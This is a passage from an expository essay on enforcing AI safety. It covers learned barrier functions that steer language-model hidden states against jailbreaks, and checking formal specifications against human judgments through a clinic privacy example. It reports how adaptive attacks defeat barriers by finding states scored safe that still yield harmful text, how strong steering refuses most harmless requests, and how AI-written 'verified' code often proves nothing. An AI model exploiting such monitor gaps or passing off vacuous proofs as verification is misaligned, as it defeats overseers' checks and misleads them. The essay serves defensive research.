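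As the model writes, its hidden state moves from point to point. Control engineers use a control barrier function to keep a moving point inside a region. This function, *b*, gives every state *h* a score, and the safe set contains the states with b(h) ≥ 0. For a car, the score might be the distance to the vehicle in front minus two metres.

The engineers then limit how fast the score may fall:

rate of change of b(h) ≥ −α b(h)

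α is a positive number that they choose. Suppose it is 0.5 per second. With a score of 10 metres, the car may close the gap at up to 5 metres per second, and with a score of 1 metre, at up to 0.5 metres per second. At zero, the score must not fall. A car that starts inside the safe set and always obeys the condition therefore stays inside, which is forward invariance. Outside the set, b(h) is negative, so the condition requires the score to rise. The condition corresponds to the second check in a proof by induction, but applies to a state that changes continuously.

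A controller can add this protection to any driver. It keeps the driver's action if that action satisfies the condition, and otherwise substitutes the closest action that does.

The car's engineers can write *b* as a formula because they can measure distance. Nobody has a formula for harm in terms of 1,536 activations, so a program has to learn *b* for a language model.

### SaP and its flat boundaries

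Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learned a safe set with flat sides. Their method, SaP (Safety Polytope), first uses a small encoder to turn the hidden state into a list of features, *f*. It then learns a set of linear conditions of the form

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ

where φₖ is a list of weights and ξₖ is a threshold. As *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) puts the definition, a state counts as safe only if it satisfies every condition. Each condition has a flat boundary, and together the boundaries enclose a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. If the hidden state falls outside while the model is writing, SaP searches for a nearby state inside and lets the model continue from there. The model's weights stay the same.

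Chen and colleagues tested SaP against nine kinds of attack meant to make a model produce harmful text. SaP reduced the share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama 2 7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B, and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed. But under many attacks, SaP could make Ministral-8B produce incoherent text.

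They also tried an ordinary neural classifier in place of the polytope. On Llama 2 it labelled 97.3% of test examples correctly, against 91.2% for the polytope, but it was a worse defence when they used it to steer the model. One likely reason is that steering pushes the hidden state into regions with no training examples, and accuracy on ordinary examples is weak evidence of how well the classifier works there. A team that plans to enforce a classifier should therefore test it while it is steering the model.

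Flat boundaries also limit which safe sets SaP can learn. If two points satisfy all the linear conditions, so does every point between them. Suppose a single feature is safe at 0 and 2 but unsafe at 1. No set of linear conditions can accept 0 and 2 while rejecting 1, but the curved barrier b(f) = (f − 1)² − 0.25 can.

### Training the barriers in BarrierSteer

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses small neural networks as barriers to learn curved boundaries. Its system, BarrierSteer, also replaces SaP's search with a formula. On Qwen2-1.5B, this cuts the time to correct one token from 191 milliseconds to 2.4 milliseconds.

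To build the training data, the researchers collected each model's responses to prompts based on 320 harmful behaviours, and kept 80 other behaviours for testing. An automatic classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of safety tests, labelled each response safe or unsafe. The researchers then recorded the hidden state at layer 20 for every token and gave each state the label of the response it came from. For Qwen2-1.5B, this produced 2,340,020 safe states and 412,082 unsafe ones.

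By default, BarrierSteer trains four barriers together. Training penalises any barrier that gives a safe state a negative score, and it penalises the group if no barrier gives an unsafe state a clearly negative score. The aim is for safe states to pass all four barriers and for unsafe states to fail at least one.

Each token inherits the label of the whole reply, so the labels are less precise than the number of examples suggests. If an employer asks the clinic's assistant about an employee and it replies, "I have checked her calendar. She is on the oncology ward every Tuesday," every token is labeled "unsafe", including those in the harmless first sentence. A safe reply to the same request could begin with the same sentence, such as "I have checked her calendar. She is back on Monday." The hidden states in the two opening sentences would be identical, because they depend only on the request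 and the text so far, but their labels would be opposite, so no barrier could fit both.

Tran and colleagues defend the method by arguing that a hidden state summarises the whole context rather than the current word. This is reasonable when the reply's likely content is already clear from the request, because the barrier can then intervene before any harmful text appears. The argument is weaker when the harm depends on a choice the model has yet to make. SaP has a different mismatch, because it learns from the last token of each response but applies the result to every token.

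### The smallest correction

At each token, BarrierSteer compares the previous hidden state, h₍ₜ₋₁₎, with the one the model proposes, hₜ. If every barrier gives the proposed state a score of at least zero, the model continues undisturbed. Otherwise BarrierSteer looks for the move *u* that is closest to the proposed move, hₜ − h₍ₜ₋₁₎, and satisfies

∇b(hₜ) · u + α b(hₜ) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b(hₜ) points in the direction that raises the score fastest, so the first term estimates how much the move will raise the score. The corrected state is h₍ₜ₋₁₎ + u.

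If the hidden state h is a single number and b(h) = h, the gradient of b is 1 and the safe set is h ≥ 0. Let α be 0.01.

| | Starting inside | Starting outside |
|---|---|---|
| Previous state | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Proposed state | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Proposed move | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Condition | u − 0.002 ≥ 0 | u − 0.005 ≥ 0 |
| Chosen move | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Corrected state | 0.402 | −0.295 |

In the first case, the correction cancels the move out of the safe set and adds a tiny push inwards. In the second, the state improves but remains outside, and the model writes its next token from that state. If the model kept proposing −0.5, and each correction started from the last corrected state, the state would take 60 tokens to reach the boundary. With α = 1, the corrected states would be 0.6 and 0.2, so the second state would be back inside the safe set after one token.

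BarrierSteer is more permissive than the car's controller in one respect. It evaluates the condition at the proposed state, and only if that state is outside the safe set. The score can therefore fall from 0.4 to 0.001 in a single token without correction. The ordinary condition, with the same α, would let it fall by only about 0.004.

### Combining several barriers

An operator may want to enforce several constraints at once, such as one against violence and another against disclosing private information. BarrierSteer merges their barriers into one:

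B(h) = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κb₁(h)) + … + e^(−κb_K(h)) )

*K* is the number of barriers, and κ is a positive number that controls how closely *B* follows the lowest score. With scores of 0.2 and 0.5 and κ = 10, *B* is 0.195. *B* never exceeds the lowest score, so if B(h) ≥ 0, the state passes every barrier.

To test this, Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers for Qwen2-1.5B, each on one category of risk, such as copyright, cyberattacks or private information. Without any barrier, 22.8% of responses to prompts from all 14 categories were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

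Each single barrier worked across all the categories, which is a reason for caution about what the barriers had learned. The one trained on copyright left 5.7% of responses harmful, and the one trained on private information left 4.8%. That breadth is useful in a general defence, but it gives little reason to call the second one a privacy barrier. Showing that a learned direction represents the concept it is named after requires a separate check.

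The second reason is the choice of κ. If all 14 barriers give the same score *v*, then B = v − ln(14)/κ. With κ = 0.01, the value used for the main result, that is about v − 264. Unless the individual scores run into the hundreds, *B* is far below zero even when every barrier passes. BarrierSteer still makes a correction only when some barrier fails, but it sizes the correction by how far *B* is below zero. With κ = 50, *B* stays within about 0.05 of the lowest score, which is closer to enforcing 14 constraints together. The harmful rate was then 7.6%, worse than the average single barrier. The low rate at κ = 0.01 may therefore come largely from larger corrections. The experiment used α = 1 and reported only harmful responses, so it doesn't show how many harmless requests the combined barriers spoiled.

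### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 in *Barrier Steering* concerns the merged barrier *B* and a single correction. It states that the chosen move satisfies

∇B(h) · u + α B(h) ≥ 0

and draws two conclusions about the hidden state under a local model of how it moves. If the state is in the safe set, the correction preserves the condition B(h) ≥ 0. If the state is outside, its shortfall shrinks by at least a factor of e^(−α) per step. With α = 0.01, that is a reduction of about 1%.

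The theorem and its use as a safety guarantee depend on three assumptions:

- The barriers are smooth, so that they have gradients.
- Over one step, the hidden state moves as the controller commands, and the difference between consecutive states is a good estimate of its motion.
- The barriers capture the intended property.

BarrierSteer satisfies the first assumption by using smooth networks. The second assumption makes controlling the hidden state much easier than controlling a car, because a car's controller must allow for momentum, whereas BarrierSteer overwrites the hidden state directly. But this assumption is local, and the hidden states of consecutive tokens may be far apart.

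With a curved barrier, BarrierSteer can move a state out of the safe set even when its formula is followed correctly. Let b(h) = 1 − h², so that the safe set runs from −1 to 1, and let α be 1. Suppose the previous state is −0.99, just inside the safe set, and the model proposes 1.5. At 1.5, the score is −1.25 and the slope is −3, so the condition is −3u − 1.25 ≥ 0, and BarrierSteer chooses u = −0.417. Moving left from 1.5 would lead back towards the safe set, but BarrierSteer applies the move from −0.99, so the corrected state is −1.407, which is outside.

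Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a single correction can leave the hidden state outside the safe set and that they offer no worst-case guarantee about the generated text. BarrierSteer corrects the state at layer 20, but later layers can still turn a state with a good score into a harmful word. The model, not the controller, then computes the hidden state for the next token.

The third assumption is not part of the mathematics. If someone swapped the labels "safe" and "unsafe" before training, Theorem 1 would still hold, but BarrierSteer would steer the model towards harmful text.

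### How the barriers performed

Tran and colleagues tested the third assumption indirectly, by checking whether keeping the hidden state near the learned safe set prevents harmful text. They first used nine standard attacks. All nine had also been used to produce training data, but for different harmful behaviours. They then used attacks that adapt to the defended model. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced harmful output.

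| Model | Standard tests, undefended | Standard tests, defended | Adapted attacks, undefended | Adapted attacks, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 |

On the standard tests, BarrierSteer did far better than SaP, which left 23.9% on Ministral-8B. The figure in SaP's own paper is 3.3%, but the figures aren't comparable because Tran and colleagues tested every method on behaviours absent from its training data.

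The zero for Gemma means that the HarmBench classifier found no harmful responses in the standard tests. This result is less conclusive than it looks because the same classifier labelled the training responses. If it misses some kinds of harmful response, the barrier probably learned to miss them too, and the tests would not count those failures.

The adapted attacks are more informative. Gemma's 53% is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 points. The paper gives α = 0.01 for its main results, but the results for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match those listed for α = 0.1 in its complete list of settings. At α = 0.01, adapted attacks succeeded against Gemma 73% of the time, slightly more often than against the undefended model.

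Stronger steering did not solve the problem on Gemma. At α = 1, a hundred times the stated setting, the rate was still 67%, although it was zero on the standard tests. If the barrier had classified the states behind these outputs as unsafe, the stronger steering should have helped. More likely, the attacks found states that the barrier scored well but that still led the model to write harmful text. If so, the controller was enforcing the formal property, but satisfying that property no longer prevented harmful output. An attacker who searches for a barrier's mistakes will find more of them than random sampling would, and so will any optimiser that selects among actions.

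On Qwen2-1.5B, stronger steering did reduce the success of adapted attacks, but at a high price.

| | Undefended | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output, adapted attacks | 62% | 25% | 13% | 3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 28% | 29% | 60% | 77% |
| MMLU score | 56% | 56% | 50% | 38% |

The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting excessive refusal. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. At α = 1, the model is hard to exploit partly because it is hard to use even for legitimate tasks. If the clinic's assistant behaved like this, it would rarely disclose a diagnosis, but it would also turn away most patients who asked for an appointment. Even a partial constraint has to avoid this kind of error.

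Even gentle steering may make a model less capable. Qwen2-1.5B answered 24.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, without a defence and about 13% with BarrierSteer at α = 0.001. SaP and two simpler steering methods produced similar drops, so the cause may be something in the set-up they share rather than the barriers.

### Carrying a guarantee back to the world

Suppose that the controller worked perfectly and the hidden state never left the learned safe set. A patient would benefit only if every situation with a hidden state in that set were safe for her. Lutkus and colleagues set the same condition for physical systems, and their work also shows how to find the largest set that meets it. Let *E* be the encoder, which turns a real situation into a hidden state. Take every unsafe situation, find its hidden state and exclude that state. In symbols,

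S_z = ( E( S_xᶜ ) )ᶜ

where S_x is the set of safe situations and ᶜ means "everything not in".

In the two-vehicle example, the encoder keeps the cars' relative position and the controlled car's heading, but drops their location on the map. This loses no safety information, because safety depends only on the distance between the cars. The controller needs an extra margin only because the model of the car leaves out some forces. These forces can change the distance by up to 1 unit per second, and α is 2, so the margin is 1/2. The controller therefore enforces a distance of 5 to guarantee 4.5.

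The clinic is in a worse position. In each of four hypothetical situations, its assistant is about to answer. *P*, *Q* and *R* stand for the assistant's hidden states.

| Situation | Hidden state | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a patient when her appointment is | P | yes |
| Telling a treating doctor the diagnosis of an unconscious patient | Q | yes |
| Telling an employer the same thing, after he has sent exactly the message that the doctor would send | Q | no |
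| Telling an employer who says he is her employer | R | no |

The doctor and the impostor share a hidden state because the model receives the same text from both. The condition excludes *Q* and *R*, leaving only *P*, so the assistant is safe but refuses the doctor. If the clinic puts *Q* back into the safe set, the impostor gets the diagnosis. A better barrier can't help, because any function of the hidden state gives the same output for both. The clinic needs information from outside the conversation, such as a verified login, and must get it into the hidden state.

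In other cases the decisive fact is in the input but the encoder drops it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies this with a simulated ball in a maze. It groups similar hidden states and actions into cells, and defines the overlap as the share of safe cases that fall into a cell with at least one unsafe case. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe case in the data must refuse at least that share of the safe cases. For the clinic's four situations, with each hidden state as a cell, the overlap is one half, so the filter has to refuse one of the two safe requests.

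The maze contained a block visible to the camera. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. They compared two filters. One used the robot's existing hidden state, which the robot had learned by predicting what happens next. The other used the output of a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

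| | Existing hidden state | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, when the block was the cause | 15.3% | 2.9% |

The researchers calibrated both filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions, and both did. But the first filter's mistakes were concentrated on the block, which it could not detect. Similarly, a clinic's barrier could miss only 2% of disclosures overall but nearly all disclosures to impostors.

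BarrierSteer resembles the first filter because it reads the hidden state of a model trained to write text. A large language model may well preserve more of the information that matters for safety than the maze robot did, but this can't be assumed. According to *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), safe control in a hidden space generally relies on the state revealing the variables that safety depends on, and can produce unsafe behaviour when the state doesn't reveal them.

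The missing variable can also become more dangerous over time. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system with one visible number and one hidden number that grows exponentially. The system becomes less safe as the hidden number grows, but the visible number stays constant and the model predicts it perfectly. The barrier therefore always classifies the system as safe, and no monitor that sees only the visible number and the controller's actions can detect the failure. The clinic could face a similar problem if an employer asked one innocent question a day, each in a new conversation. Every hidden state would look harmless, while the employer learned more and more about the patient.

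When the hidden variable stays within limits, a guarantee can still carry over, but the designer has to build a second margin into the barrier, in addition to the one for model errors. If real safety is scored so that safe situations get at least zero, this second margin is the largest difference in score between situations that share a hidden state. If the two margins together use up the barrier's whole range, the guarantee covers nothing.

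An encoder can predict well and behave well in tests without supporting any guarantee. The same paper demonstrates this by estimating the margins for a simulated cart that balances a pole and must stay on a track. The researchers trained 30 encoders to predict the cart's motion, and another 30 that also had to make the cart's position recoverable from the hidden state. The encoders with the extra requirement predicted the motion slightly worse on average, but their median second margin was 0.03, compared with 0.80 for the others, on a scale where 1 is the centre of the track and 0 is its edge. The estimated guarantee applied in some region for 29 of these 30 encoders. It applied nowhere for the encoders trained only to predict motion, although all but one of them kept the cart on the track.

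The clinic can't calculate these margins because it has no measurement of privacy to compare with the hidden state. But it could still use scene pairs by reusing the relevant edits from its symmetry tests, such as adding the patient's free consent, and checking whether the barrier's score changes.

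## Checking a written property against what people meant

The clinic can't measure privacy directly, but it can ask people whether they would accept a particular disclosure. Unlike a proof, their answers can show that a written rule forbids disclosures they would accept or allows ones they would reject.

### Valid proofs of the wrong property

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a valid proof about the wrong formula. A programmer wants the largest number in a list, but the formula, named `MaxCorrect`, requires only that the result be at least zero. The name has no effect on the proof, so a verifier accepts a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

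An AI-written program may state no useful formula. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 solutions to Python exercises using an earlier team's method, which first writes each program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of them. But 94.7% of the accepted solutions stated no condition on the result, so the verifier had checked little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. Another 3.4% stated a condition within the program, which may have been a good one, and only 1.9% referred to a separate specification (the formal properties a program should satisfy). The method was not meant to prove more than this, but a reader who saw only "99.1% verified" would probably assume it had proved more.

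The researchers also built a system that accepts a program only if it refers to a specification. On two sets of exercises, 11.5% and 14.8% of the accepted programs failed hidden tests. A specification that misses part of the task would produce such failures, though some of them may have other causes.

Lahiri concludes in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because what the user meant is not written down anywhere else. A computer can still help by comparing the specification with the user's judgments of examples.

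### Soundness and completeness

Lahiri uses two measures. A specification is sound if it accepts valid behaviour, and complete if it rejects wrong behaviour. (In program analysis, a "sound" tool is usually one that misses no errors, which is closer to what Lahiri calls completeness.)

Both measures can start from a set of tests, each an input with its correct output. To measure soundness, a program checks whether the specification accepts the correct outputs. Completeness requires wrong outputs, so the program makes some by altering the correct ones. This borrows from mutation testing, in which engineers plant small errors in a program and count how many its tests catch. As shares, the measures are:

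soundness = correct outputs accepted / all correct outputs

completeness = altered outputs rejected / all altered outputs

One of Lahiri's examples is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that no element appear twice in the result. Expert reviewers rated it "strong". For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3, and a tester might alter that result in four ways.

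| Output | Alteration | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | none | accepts | accepts |
| 2, 3, 4 | adds a wrong element | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | repeats an element | rejects | rejects |
| 2 | drops an element | accepts | rejects |
| empty | drops both elements | accepts | rejects |

GPT-4's specification accepts the correct output, so its soundness here is 100%, but it rejects only two of the four wrong outputs, so its completeness is 50%. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it for any input, and a verifier could prove this. The corrected specification requires an element to be in the result *exactly when* it is in both lists, and it rejects all four wrong outputs.

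The completeness score depends on which alterations the tester makes. If the tester had only added and repeated elements, GPT-4's specification would have scored 100%. Lahiri therefore wants alterations that resemble the mistakes people and AI systems actually make. An altered output may also be correct. For example, if the program returns 3, 2, only the user can say whether the order matters.

### A privacy rule and twelve cases

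Suppose the clinic drafts a new rule: "Disclose a diagnosis only to the patient or to a health professional." Its staff and some patients then judge twelve possible disclosures.

| | Who would receive the diagnosis | People's verdict | Consent on record | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient, who asks for it | acceptable | yes | permits |
| 2 | Her own doctor, at an appointment | acceptable | yes | permits |
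| 3 | A specialist she has agreed to see | acceptable | yes | permits |
| 4 | A pharmacist she has asked for advice | acceptable | yes | permits |
| 5 | A nurse she has agreed to have visit her | acceptable | yes | permits |
| 6 | A hospital doctor treating her while she is unconscious | acceptable | no | permits |
| 7 | Her husband, at her request | acceptable | yes | blocks |
| 8 | Her insurer, for a claim she has made | acceptable | yes | blocks |
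| 9 | Her employer, who asks why she is away | unacceptable | no | blocks |
| 10 | A curious neighbour | unacceptable | no | blocks |
| 11 | Her employer, who made her sign a consent form by threatening to dismiss her | unacceptable | yes | blocks |
| 12 | A doctor at the clinic who is not treating her and is only curious | unacceptable | no | permits |

The draft permits six of the eight acceptable disclosures and blocks three of the four unacceptable ones, so it scores 75% on both measures.

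The clinic might now add a condition about consent. The effect depends on whether it joins the condition to the draft with "and" or "or".

| Rule | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 6/8 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Draft *and* consent on record | 5/8 = 62.5% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Draft *or* consent on record | 8/8 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Permit everything | 8/8 = 100% | 0/4 = 0% |
| Permit nothing | 0/8 = 0% | 4/4 = 100% |

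With "and", the rule blocks the curious doctor but also the unconscious patient's doctor. With "or", it gives the diagnosis to the husband and the insurer, but also to the employer who made the threat.

The clinic should report both scores, because one alone leaves out too much. A property that permits everything matches people's judgments in eight of the twelve cases, only one fewer than the draft. A property that permits nothing has perfect completeness and is easy to prove. If the clinic wants only a partial constraint, soundness matters more than completeness.

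Twelve cases are enough to find faults in a rule but too few to estimate how often it fails. Even if the four unacceptable cases were a random sample, a score of three out of four would give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the true rate.

### Asking about the cases that divide the candidates

People have limited patience for judging cases, so it helps to ask about the most informative ones. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research, does this for programs. A user describes a function in ordinary language, and a language model writes several candidate programs and several possible tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and ranks the tests by

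score = smaller group / larger group

where the groups are the candidates that pass the test and those that fail it. An even split scores 1, and a test on which all the candidates agree scores 0. The user says whether the highest-ranked test is right, and TiCoder discards the candidates that disagree with the answer.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this with 15 programmers. Each did three tasks that asked them to find the one correct program among five. The programmers judged the programs correctly 40% of the time when they only saw the five programs, 84% when they first answered yes-or-no questions about two tests, and 64% when they supplied the expected outputs themselves. The 64% result was not significantly better than the 40%.

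The rise from 40% to 84% is large, but each figure comes from only about 15 attempts at small exercises. The researchers also picked tests that would eliminate one or two wrong programs, so participants who answered correctly had fewer programs left to choose from. Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, although nine of the 15 were academics.

One task asked for the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. The clinic could similarly get different verdicts depending on whether it asks "May the assistant tell the insurer?" or "What should the assistant tell the insurer?"

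A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so the researchers consider it essential to let users skip a question. In a larger test with no human participants, they used a correct program to answer the questions, and the share of correct first suggestions rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions. No such source of always-correct answers exists for privacy.

The clinic could use the same method to choose between the draft, the "and" version and the "or" version. Asking people about the neighbour wouldn't help, because all three versions block that disclosure. Only the "and" version blocks disclosure in the unconscious patient's case, so if people accept that disclosure, the "and" version is ruled out. Of the other two, only the draft blocks disclosure to the husband, so if people accept that as well, the "or" version is the one left.

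That version and the draft both still give the diagnosis to the curious doctor, so once the "and" version is gone, the remaining candidates agree about the doctor, and the question scores 0. Questions chosen this way can't expose a mistake that all the remaining candidates share. The clinic also needs cases chosen without regard to whether the candidates disagree about them.

After seeing all twelve verdicts, the clinic might write a fourth rule permitting disclosure to the patient, to a professional who is treating her, or to anyone else if she has freely agreed to it. This rule scores 100% on both measures, but the clinic wrote it to fit these cases, so the score is weak evidence of how it would do on others. The rule is also harder to ground than the draft, because something has to determine whether a professional is treating the patient and whether she agreed freely.

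### Translating a policy with a language model

Many organisations have a privacy policy in prose, which a language model can translate into formal rules. Some translation errors make a rule too strict. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written programs and specifications, a model wrote "less than" where the task needed "at most", and so excluded valid inputs. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) notes that earlier systems were less accurate on policies with several clauses, and that models may add people, resources or attributes that are not in the policy. According to *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), ambiguous or context-dependent wording can lead to incomplete or incorrect rules.

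Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) want to check chatbots' answers against company policies. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, they trained a small model to translate sentences into logic and used a solver to compare its formulas with reference translations. The model's first attempt was logically equivalent to the reference 44% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts was equivalent 55% of the time. The test sentences came from a collection of reasoning problems, not from policies, and larger models may do better. This comparison requires reference formulas, which a clinic translating its own policy for the first time would not have.

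A clinic could borrow a step from their training method, in which they ask a larger model for ten translations of the same sentence and group the logically equivalent ones. If there are several groups, the sentence may be ambiguous, and the clinic can ask people about a case where the groups differ. Even if all ten translations are equivalent, the model may have misinterpreted the sentence the same way each time.

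In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for agents that work with patient records. They then replayed recorded runs through the translated rules and some technical rules taken from existing software. Among runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, the rules blocked all of those involving attempts to manipulate the agent and 94% to 100% of those on ordinary tasks.

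Mondl and colleagues count these blocks as policy violations, but they measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, not whether the agent remained useful. Some of the runs may have been blocked correctly, but without a clinician's verdict on each, we can't tell from the result whether the rules are a good translation. A rule that forbids all writing would have scored 100%. The researchers warn that developers tend to switch off protections that are too strict.

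A translation can also make a rule empty. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a model that had to formalise the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. A clinic could make the same mistake with a rule that begins "if the recipient's type is `employer`". If its software records employers as `organisation`, the rule never applies, so the assistant satisfies it whatever it tells employers.

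Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which an AI agent formalised graduate-level mathematics. The proof checker could read 89.5% of the agent's statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), which proposes a proof checker for financial rules, acknowledges that its results are correct relative to the formalised statement. It then says that this effectively neutralises the risk of "hallucinated compliance", which is too strong. If the translation omits an exception, the checker will accept a valid proof about the rule without that exception.

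Some checks catch part of this. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends confirming that every requirement in the prose has at least one formal rule, then searching the rules for contradictions and surprising permissions. *AudAgent* (2025) has several language models translate a privacy policy and vote on the result, which users can then correct. One model can also translate the formula back into prose for another to compare with the original. But *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) says that no automated system can confirm a translation with high certainty. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. The clinic should therefore test a translated rule on labelled cases, as it would a handwritten one.

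### What changes when the subject is a value

Lahiri's user is usually one programmer who wants one function, but privacy at a clinic concerns patients, relatives, doctors and managers, who may disagree. Suppose three of five judges accept the disclosure to the insurer and two reject it. By the majority's verdict, the draft scores 75% for both soundness and completeness. If the disclosure is counted as unacceptable, as the minority judged, the same draft scores 6/7 (86%) for soundness and 4/5 (80%) for completeness. The clinic should therefore report both pairs of scores and say which case is in dispute.

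Disclosure cases are also open-ended, so nobody can generate every kind. A tester can generate as many pairs of lists as they like, and the definition of "common elements" determines the correct answer for each. But if the tester changes a detail of a disclosure, such as replacing the patient's husband with her adult son, a person has to judge the new case. These edits resemble those in invariance tests of a model's behaviour, but here they test the rule itself.

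People may also change their minds when they see what a rule would do. A judge might say that an employer should never learn a diagnosis without consent, then hear about the first-aider helping a collapsed employee. The judge's new verdict may be closer to what they meant all along. But if judges revise their verdicts after seeing the rule's score, they may just be changing them to make the rule pass.

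### A procedure for the clinic

These steps deal with disagreement and revision without hiding either:

1. Choose the judges, and include people the rule is meant to protect. A panel of managers can't establish what patients mean by privacy.
2. Collect cases from real requests and complaints. For each acceptable disclosure, write variants that change the recipient, the purpose, the amount of information or the consent. Add cases on which the candidate rules disagree.
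3. Before anyone drafts a rule, set aside about a third of the cases. Keep variants of the same case together, or the drafters will in effect have seen the cases they are supposed to be tested on.
4. Have each judge label the cases alone, without seeing any rule's verdict. Let them answer "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "can't tell", and ask for a reason.
5. Tell the judges what would happen to the people in each case, let them discuss it, and record any new verdict beside the old one, with the reason for the change.
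6. Score the rule on the cases where the judges agree. List the disputed cases separately, with the scores that each side's verdicts would give.
7. When the rule is final, run it on the cases set aside. If the drafters then change the rule in response, those cases are no longer a fair test, and they need new ones.

The fourth rule shows why the clinic needs the last step. The rule passed all twelve cases, but it would block disclosure to the first-aider, who isn't treating the patient as a professional and whom the patient hasn't agreed to tell. If that case were among those set aside, the clinic would find the problem before it affected patients.

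The number of cases limits what the clinic can claim. If a rule makes no mistakes on 100 acceptable disclosures drawn at random from real requests, its true error rate on such requests could still be about 3%. Cases invented to be difficult are better for finding faults, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate on real requests.

### Proofs get cheaper

Formal verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026)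 reports that the work took a few weeks.

The proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries. They show that, for any input under 64 megabytes, each program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (an assertion is a condition the programmers wrote into the code). They assume a single-threaded program and a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and they don't rule out other kinds of bug.

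Anthropic and Theorem took these properties from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and watch for failures. The properties were therefore easy to validate, since almost no one wants a library to crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with a harder kind of error, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work but rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an assistant might tell an employer about a patient's illness while the program keeps running normally.

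Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make verification much cheaper, partly because a model's bad proofs do no harm if a checker rejects them. But a checker doesn't reject a badly chosen rule. By November 2026, Keles had written in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people had stopped asking how to prove something and started asking what they could prove about it. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, say the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling.

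Suppose a project needs ten months of proof work and two months of validation. If AI cuts the proof work to one month, validation rises from a sixth of the total time to two-thirds. AI can also save some of the validation time by drafting rules and suggesting cases, but the clinic still has to find patients, give them time to judge the cases and hear why they disagree.

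## Checking that an internal variable represents the value

Patients can judge a written rule by reading it, but they can't do that when the clinic's software sets `disclosed` from a language model's hidden state. The variable is then a number computed from thousands of activations, and "disclosure" is only the name an engineer gave it. Barriers learned from labelled hidden states have the same problem. Someone has to test whether the number corresponds to the intended value or to something that merely appeared alongside it in the training texts.

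### Training a probe

The usual tool is a linear probe. An engineer collects texts that contain a concept and texts that don't, runs them through the model, and records the hidden state *h* at one layer, often averaged over the tokens of each text. The probe computes

s = w · h + b

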